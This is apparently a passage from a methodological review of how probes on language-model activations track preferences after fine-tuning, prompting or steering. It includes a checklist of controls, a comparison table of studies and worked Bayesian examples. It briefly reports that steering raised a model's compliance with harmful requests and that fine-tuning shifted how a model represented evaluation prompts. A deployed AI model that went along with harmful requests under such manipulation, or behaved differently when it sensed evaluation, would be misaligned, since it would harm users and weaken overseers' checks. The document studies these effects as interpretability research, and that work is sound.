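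Changing the prompt can make a probe less reliable even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) added meaningless padding to a prompt for Gemma-2-2B, matched in length to the prompts they were studying. The padding changed the model's activations and made probes transfer less well. If a probe fails to transfer after a persona prompt is added, that is therefore weak evidence of new values unless the researcher also tests a padded prompt. The equivalent control for an edit made by training is the benign fine-tune that Vetter and colleagues used.

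### Refitted probes that succeed too easily

A refitted probe has the opposite weakness, because it will use anything in the activations that predicts the new choices, including facts that the original model also represented. A text-encoder baseline shows how much of the result the wording alone can explain, but the estimate depends on the test set. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on one set of prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on another. The probe and the baseline should therefore be tested on the same held-out options, and preferably also on a second set from another source.

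Restricting the probe also makes it less able to fit random labels. When Hewitt and Liang limited the rank of their linear probe's weights to 10, its accuracy on random labels fell from 71.2 to 64.0 per cent, while its accuracy on real labels fell only from 97.2 to 97.0. In a before-and-after comparison, both probes should have the same restrictions and the same number of training options. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from how the researcher fitted them.

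Neither measure replaces the third probe from the citizens' assembly test, which predicts the new utilities from the original model's activations.

### Layers chosen on the test set

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best result. If they choose the layer using test scores, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 60 per cent at each of 40 layers, and the test uses 1,000 pairs. Each score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If the errors were independent across layers, the best layer would score about 63 per cent on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the inflation is usually smaller.

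Choosing a layer on the test data inflates accuracy by an amount that varies between studies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the layer on separate data lowered accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, the average reduction was 0.034 and the largest was 0.191. In 9 of that paper's 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output layer only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

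A preference comparison is particularly vulnerable to selection bias if the researcher uses a fixed layer for the original model and the best of many layers for the edited one. Any accuracy gained by luck in choosing the layer then looks like an effect of the edit. The usual remedy is *nested cross-validation*, which chooses the layer using only part of the training data, tests it on data not used in the choice, and repeats this for other splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 such splits, and the most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16. A change in the best layer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the preference information moved.

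### Readings that change within a conversation

A probe's readings can reverse without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and fitted a probe to separate factual answers from false ones. Their *margin* is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher overall.

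The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day". The factuality probe's margin turned negative within a few turns, as did that of a similar probe for ethical and unethical answers. The factuality probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give instead of which was true, so the researchers trained a second one on data that also included opposite-day examples.

Even this second probe reversed during two longer conversations, one in which the model claimed spiritual powers and eventually described itself as a god, and another in which it discussed its own consciousness. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic but roughly unchanged for general science questions. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, the subject of the first conversation, but only from 99 to 95 per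 cent on general questions.

Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as those the model took part in. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Stories that were clearly fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. They tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer was given, so they could not test whether the representations caused the answer.

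The effect of steering can also reverse. In a separate test, steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely to do so after the chakra conversation. The direction used for the consciousness questions had a consistent effect.

If the original and preference-edited models each write their own half of a conversation, the two texts will diverge, and the probe may react to the differences between the texts. Both models should therefore process the same transcript. Lampinen and colleagues' results with replayed scripts suggest that this is a reasonable substitute for a live conversation. The researcher should take readings at several points, including the start, and compare the two models at each. The original model's variation across conversations is a useful baseline. If that variation is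 as large as the difference between the two models, the difference is weak evidence that training changed the encoding.

### A checklist for value probes

- Set aside whole options, with all their rewordings, before fitting any probe, and test both models on the same ones.
- Score every pair in both orders, and average the two results.
- Count the inputs that truncation makes identical in each model, and score ties as half correct.
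- Choose layers and probe settings on separate data, with the same rule for both models.
- Fit the same kind of probe to random topic labels and to utilities shuffled within topics, in both models.
- Compare a refitted probe with a text-only baseline and with a probe fitted to the new utilities on the original model's activations.
- Compare how probes rank the options instead of comparing raw scores.
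- Check the transferred probe on pairs whose choice did not change, with and without realignment.
- Test a benign fine-tune, or a padded prompt if the edit was a prompt.
- Have both models process identical text, and take readings at several points in a conversation.

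## What to conclude when internal and behavioural evidence disagree

A probe can pass every item on that checklist and still disagree with the model's choices. After an edit, the model may choose differently while the probe still finds its old ranking, or its activations may change while its choices stay the same. The right conclusion depends on which of these happened and on whether anyone has tested what causes the choices.

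### The cases side by side

Few experiments measured both choices and activations before and after an edit. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) did so in an experiment that trained 50 models to prefer one word each. The table compares it with the other main cases. For studies that did not ask a model to choose between options, the fourth column gives the behaviour they measured instead.

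| Study | Intervention | Instrument | Did choices change? | Did internals change? | Did the study test cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Fine-tuning on a simulated assembly's votes | Choices only | Yes, agreement rose from 73.2 to 90.6% | No measurement | No |
| Gilg and colleagues, prompted personas | Persona prompt | Transferred probe | Yes | Yes, partly along the old axis | Yes, by steering Gemma |
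| Gilg and colleagues, trained characters | DPO, then fine-tuning | Transferred probe | Yes | Yes, partly along the old axis | No |
| Gilg and colleagues, sadist | Fine-tuning and persona prompt | Transferred and refitted probes | Yes | Yes, and the old probe failed | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | DPO towards one word | Fixed axis from a guessing game | Yes, from 27 to 88% | Yes, but by much less | Only in the original model |
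| Du and colleagues, truth | Ordinary post-training | Directions and patching | Not a target of the training | Hardly | Yes |
| Du and colleagues, refusal | Ordinary post-training | Directions | Yes, Llama's refusals rose from 21 to 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | Fine-tuning on harmful answers | Sparse autoencoder | Yes, in open-ended answers | Yes, persona features rose | Yes, by steering |
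| Sinha and colleagues | Six preference-training methods | Refitted probes and crosscoders | No measurement, only chat quality | Depended on the method | No |
| Laubrock | Post-training, and a small set of authorship labels | Probes and patching | Yes, in answers about authorship | Little, in the text's encoding | Yes, for post-training |
| Lee and colleagues' toxicity study | DPO against toxic text | Stored vectors that a probe picked out | Yes, toxicity fell | The vectors stayed, the activations moved | Yes, by scaling the keys |
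| Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on far-right posts | Refitted probes | No measurement | Yes, the political ranking reversed | No |

Among the studies that asked models to choose between options, only the one on prompted personas combines an internal comparison with a causal test on the changed model, and prompting does not change the weights. When training changes a model's preferences, a researcher has to combine evidence from studies of refusal, toxicity and authorship.

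### Choices change but the old encoding stays readable

Laubrock's authorship labels changed a model's answers but hardly changed the probe results for the texts. If changing a model's preferences had the same effect, there would be at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The late layers turn the old valuation into different answers (output remapping) | Steering the edited model along the old axis still changes its choices, perhaps in the opposite direction |
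| The late layers use another axis | Steering along the old axis works in the original model but has no effect in the edited one |
| The encoding changed somewhere the probe did not look | A probe at a later layer, or on options inside a question, follows the new choices |
| The probe is picking up the wording of the options, or what the model knows about other people's tastes | Probes for rankings that the model never held do just as well |

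The control probes should come first, because they take little work and could show that there is no conflict to explain. The search through layers and token positions comes next. Steering is worth trying only once the researcher knows where the old ranking is readable and has shown that the axis steers the original model.

A null result from one instrument is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Du and colleagues tried to explain why chat models differ from their base versions in how confident their answers are. They looked at "entropy neurons", which have little direct effect on which token the model ranks highest but adjust how sharply it favours that token. These neurons seemed the most likely source of the difference, but the same ones appeared in both versions with similar distributions, so the difference must come from somewhere else.

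### Internals change but the tested choices do not

Sinha and colleagues' result is the closest to this pattern, since DPO lowered their probe's accuracy on Llama but not the model's average chat score. Llama's score for writing did fall from 6.70 to 6.30, and its score for extracting information rose from 7.15 to 7.50, but each model gave only 80 scored replies across eight categories, so shifts of this size could be noise. Either way, quality scores cannot show that the model's preferences stayed the same.

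With choices measured properly, a researcher would still have to consider five explanations:

- *Harmless drift.* Training moved the encoding, and the later layers moved with it.
- *An unused change.* The activations carry something new that does not affect behaviour.
- *A small change in valuation.* The model still prefers X to Y, but by less.
- *A change that matters elsewhere.* The tests missed the behaviour that changed.
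- *A misnamed instrument.* The direction that moved does not measure preference.

A researcher who records only which option wins can easily miss a change that doesn't reverse the preference. Suppose the mean utility gap between X and Y shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5 standard deviations of that gap. The model picks X with probability Φ(2.0), or about 0.98, before the edit and Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, afterwards, so X remains the more frequent choice.

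The most worrying explanation is that the internal change affects behaviour other than choices. An edit could raise the score of every option by the same amount, which forced choices would not reveal because the ranking would stay the same. When Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to all of Gemma's tokens, roughly a uniform shift of this kind, compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from 0 to 65 per cent. They also steered against the direction on one routine passage in long business documents with nothing wrong in them. Gemma then raised an ethical concern 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they steered on a neutral passage of similar length. A researcher who sees the preference axis move should therefore test refusals and warnings as well as choices.

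Jiang and colleagues give an example in which the value axis might measure something other than value. Other researchers had fine-tuned a Nemotron model on invented documents in which a company called Wood Labs evaluates AI systems. Before that training, prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored almost the same on the value axis as ordinary deployment prompts. Afterwards, they scored higher by about 0.7 standard deviations at one layer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluation tasks have clearer standards for success. If the second explanation is right, the rise has nothing to do with the model liking to be tested.

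Copying the edited model's activations into the original model would separate most of these explanations:

| Explanation | Effect of the copied activations on the original model |
|---|---|
| Harmless drift | Its choices change, because its later layers still read the activations in the old way |
| An unused change | None |
| A small change in valuation | Its choice probabilities shift as they did in the edited model, but the same options win |
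| A change that matters elsewhere | Its choices stay the same, but its refusals or warnings change |

An internal measure may disagree with behaviour because it measures something other than what its name suggests. Researchers can test this by steering along the measured direction on the tokens of one option and checking whether the model's preference for that option changes. The value axis failed this test. If copying representations from the edited model into the original model has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the original model may be unable to use them.

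### Both change but the old probe no longer applies

Gilg and colleagues' fine-tuned sadist is the clearest case, since the original Qwen's probe failed on it. Besides a new axis, the possible explanations are ordinary drift, the persona prompt, and a shortcut in the probe that worked only while the model behaved like a helpful assistant. Four tests, in this order, would narrow it down:

1. Measure both models with and without the persona prompt, to separate its effect from that of the new weights.
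2. Score the old probe on the pairs where the choice stayed the same. If it fails there too, realign the two models' activations and try again. A repaired probe that predicts the new choices would mean that drift had hidden a change along the old axis.
3. Fit one probe to tasks from both models. If it does well on new tasks from each, they share a direction that the old probe missed.
4. If no shared direction turns up, steer both models along the edited model's own direction. An effect in the edited model alone would be good evidence that its later layers rely on something new.

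Gilg and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter, which none of these tests covers. Their two clearest negative results, the sadist and the failed steering, both come from the larger Qwen model. A smaller model may have to represent the preferences of all its personas in a shared space, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. Fine-tuning Gemma into a sadist, and steering a large model that is not a mixture of experts, would show whether size matters. If it does, results from small models are a poor guide to what happens inside the largest ones.

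### "The old preference is decodable, so the model still has it"

This inference is tempting whenever a probe recovers the old ranking from an edited model. It needs more steps than the sentence suggests:

1. A probe recovers the old ranking from the edited model's activations.
2. So the activations contain the old ranking.
3. They contain it as the model's valuation of the options, and not only as a fact about the options or about someone else's tastes.
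4. The edited model uses that valuation.
5. A model that uses a valuation has the preference that goes with it.
6. So the edited model still has the old preference.

The claim that the probe recovers the ranking rests on a measurement that could be wrong, as Kirin's first measurements were. If the probe passes on new options, the activations do contain the ranking. But if the ranking can be worked out from the wording of the options, almost any competent model's activations would contain it too.

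Showing that the activations hold a valuation requires separate evidence. Persona probes on Gemma seemed to find preferences left over from personas that the model had not been playing, and a model can represent a ranking, such as another person's, without following it.

The most serious objection is to the claim that the edited model uses the valuation, because the probe gives the same reading whether or not the model uses the information. Gilg and colleagues define an *evaluative representation* as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They require an evaluative representation to predict the model's preferences, change when those preferences change, and alter the model's choices when a researcher steers along it. A leftover encoding fails the second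 requirement because it stayed the same when the model's choices changed. By this standard it is not an evaluative representation for the edited model, although it was one for the original.

Steering can test whether the edited model still responds to the old axis. If steering along that axis changes the model's choices, the later layers still respond to it, which makes it much less likely that the information is unused. However, steering shows that a direction can affect a choice, not that it normally does. Deleting directions can test normal use, but only if the researcher deletes enough of them to change the original model's choices. In Gemma, deleting the preference direction alone was not enough.

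Even if a causal test shows that a model still uses its old valuation, the model may not still have the old preference. Suppose the edit reversed the final rule, so that the model works out which option it used to favour and then picks the other one. It would use the old valuation in every choice, but it would be odd to say that it still prefers the option it used to favour.

The evidence still supports a weaker conclusion, that the old ranking is available inside the edited model. This matters because a small amount of further training might bring the ranking back into use, as happened with some text that models had been trained to unlearn.

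### Preferences as dispositions to choose

On one view, preferring X to Y is just being disposed to choose X over Y, and there is no further fact inside the model for a probe to find. On this view, an edit that changes the model's choices has changed its preference, and internal evidence is useful only for predicting choices that nobody has tested.

There are good reasons here to accept the view that choices come first. Elicited utilities are defined by choices, so anyone who uses them as the target for a probe has already accepted it. The view also avoids the need to decide which of many directions in a network is the real preference. Researchers who study activations often adopt something like it. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) treats a value as a function that picks an action in each situation.

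But a disposition covers every choice the model would make, and tests cover only a few of those choices. All three edits in the two-number example make the model pick Y over X, but each leads it to rank the untested option Z differently, so on the dispositional view they produce three different sets of preferences. Internals can therefore still be relevant on this view, and whether they predict untested behaviour better than the other available evidence is an empirical question.

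Liu and colleagues tested something close to this. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and fine-tuned four base models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For 49 of the values they did this with both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They then put each model into thousands of scenarios in which two values recommend different actions, and an AI judge scored how far the model followed each value. If a is the score for a value before training on some other value and a′ the score afterwards, the effect is

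(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) ÷ a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is a quarter of the way to 1, so it counts as 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 is a quarter of the way to 0, so it counts as −0.25.

Before this training, the researchers also built a direction for each value by subtracting the average activation on replies that oppose it from the average on replies that support it. They then tested whether values with similar directions also changed together. Across all pairs of values, the rank correlation between the similarity of two values and the effect of training on one on the other was 0.45 for the best activation-based methods, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of written descriptions of the values. The highest possible correlation was 0.89 rather than 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more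 than training on kindness affects honesty.

Comparing the text of example replies did better than comparing descriptions but worse than comparing activations, so the advantage of activations does not come only from having examples of behaviour. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation a reply that violated those values, as if the model had written it, and asked for more. Models trained on sets with more similar directions held to their values better (ρ = 0.43). Similarity of descriptions did not significantly predict this (ρ = 0.12).

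This result supports examining a model's activations, with some reservations. A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank, so predictions from activations would often be wrong about a particular pair of values. The second reservation favours the dispositional view, because the effects of DPO in one model correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with its effects in another. If someone has already run the training on a different model, that model's behaviour is therefore a much better guide than activations. Activations are useful when nobody has run the training yet. Liu and colleagues also compared values with one another inside models from before this training. Nobody has shown that comparing one model's activations before and after editing predicts its untested choices equally well.

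### Choices and effort

The dispositional view also has to specify which dispositions count. A person who prefers one outcome to another will usually work harder for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether language models do the same. It first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. In one version this came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without seeing what was at stake.

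| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the piece written with that change | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An instruction to make the greatest possible effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| A harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% | not given |

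The 95 per cent interval around 51.2 runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so a large effect on effort is unlikely. The essays improved when the models were told to try harder, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect it. The results for harmful outcomes show that the models took in what the sponsor would fund. The effect on effort didn't increase with larger gaps in utility, or when the models could reason before writing.

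The researchers conclude that preferences measured this way are not desires that motivate behaviour, so a worrying ranking is not necessarily a safety problem. Their evidence comes from effort on writing tasks, in models that were not the most advanced available. It does not cover decisions between courses of action, where the model's disposition to choose one option over another is itself the behaviour in question. The paper also cites earlier work in which models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences.

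A lack of extra effort is not evidence that an edit to a model's preferences was superficial. An edited model may choose according to its new utilities without working harder for the outcomes it now ranks highest, but unedited models do not work harder for their highest-ranked outcomes either.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented, to show how far a probe result should move someone's opinion. Suppose a researcher thinks output remapping and a changed encoding equally likely, at 50 per cent each. The old probe is then applied to the edited model, and it still gives the old ranking. The researcher expects this result with probability 0.9 under remapping and 0.3 under a changed encoding, where it could happen if the change was small or lay somewhere else. By Bayes' rule,

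P(remapping) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 75 per cent.

Now add some doubt about the probe. It may be picking up the wording of the options, in which case it would give the old ranking with probability 0.9 whatever the edit did. The more likely this is, the closer the two likelihoods become:

| Chance that the probe reads only the wording | Likelihood under a changed encoding | Probability of remapping |
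|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.42 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 50% |

Drift weakens the opposite inference, that the encoding has changed because the probe no longer gives the old ranking. With a sound probe, that result would have a likelihood of 0.1 under remapping and 0.7 under a changed encoding, and would raise the probability of a changed encoding to 88 per cent. If drift breaks the probe half the time regardless of what the edit did, the likelihoods become 0.55 and 0.85, and the probability is only 61 per cent.

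Two independent results of the first kind would raise the probability of remapping from 50 to 90 per cent. But probes at neighbouring layers share most of their activations and all of their training options, so they would usually be wrong together, and the second might add almost nothing.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the model switched to a different axis, which predicts the probe result as strongly as remapping does. If the three accounts start at a third each, the probe result raises remapping and a different axis to 43 per cent each and lowers a changed encoding to 14 per cent. More probes of the same kind would not separate the two leading accounts. A researcher could then steer the edited model along the old axis. If its choices move in the opposite direction to the original model's, and that result has a probability of 0.6 under remapping and 0.05 under each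 of the other accounts, the probability of remapping rises to 90 per cent. If steering does not work on the original model, as with Qwen-3.5-122B, a null result on the edited model is about equally likely under every account, so it barely changes the probabilities.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The order below can be used to decide which account of an edit is right. It applies when each method has already worked on the original model.

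1. *New choices in the format used for training.* All three accounts predict them, so they show only that the edit worked.
2. *Similarity scores for whole activation spaces, and cosines between probe weights.* CKA can equal 1 when every preference has reversed, and probes with nearly perpendicular weights can make similar predictions.
3. *A refitted probe that predicts the new choices.* It succeeds under every account, and the wording of the options may be enough for it. It ranks above similarity scores because it at least concerns the options and their order.
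4. *A rise in a feature or along a named axis.* This has a direction and a rough meaning. But the rise may be equal for all options, and the name may be wrong, as "value" may be for an axis that seems to track confidence.
5. *A transferred probe, tested on new options and compared with control probes.* This can separate a changed encoding from the other two accounts, particularly when it predicts the new choice on changed pairs and still works on unchanged ones. It cannot show what the late layers use.
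6. *Steering along the same direction in both models.* This tests whether the later layers respond to the direction, which no probe can do. A positive result counts for much more than a null one, since steering can fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.
7. *Patching between the two models, by layer and by token, in both directions.* The copied activations come from real runs, so the researcher does not have to guess the right direction, and the results show where the edit acts. Backup components and representations that the other model cannot use can still mislead.
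8. *A prediction about untested choices, made from the internals and then confirmed.* The researcher states in advance how the edited model will rank options like Z, where the accounts disagree, and then asks it. A probe that has learned the wrong thing is unlikely to pass, and someone who thinks that preferences are only dispositions to choose has no reason to reject the result.
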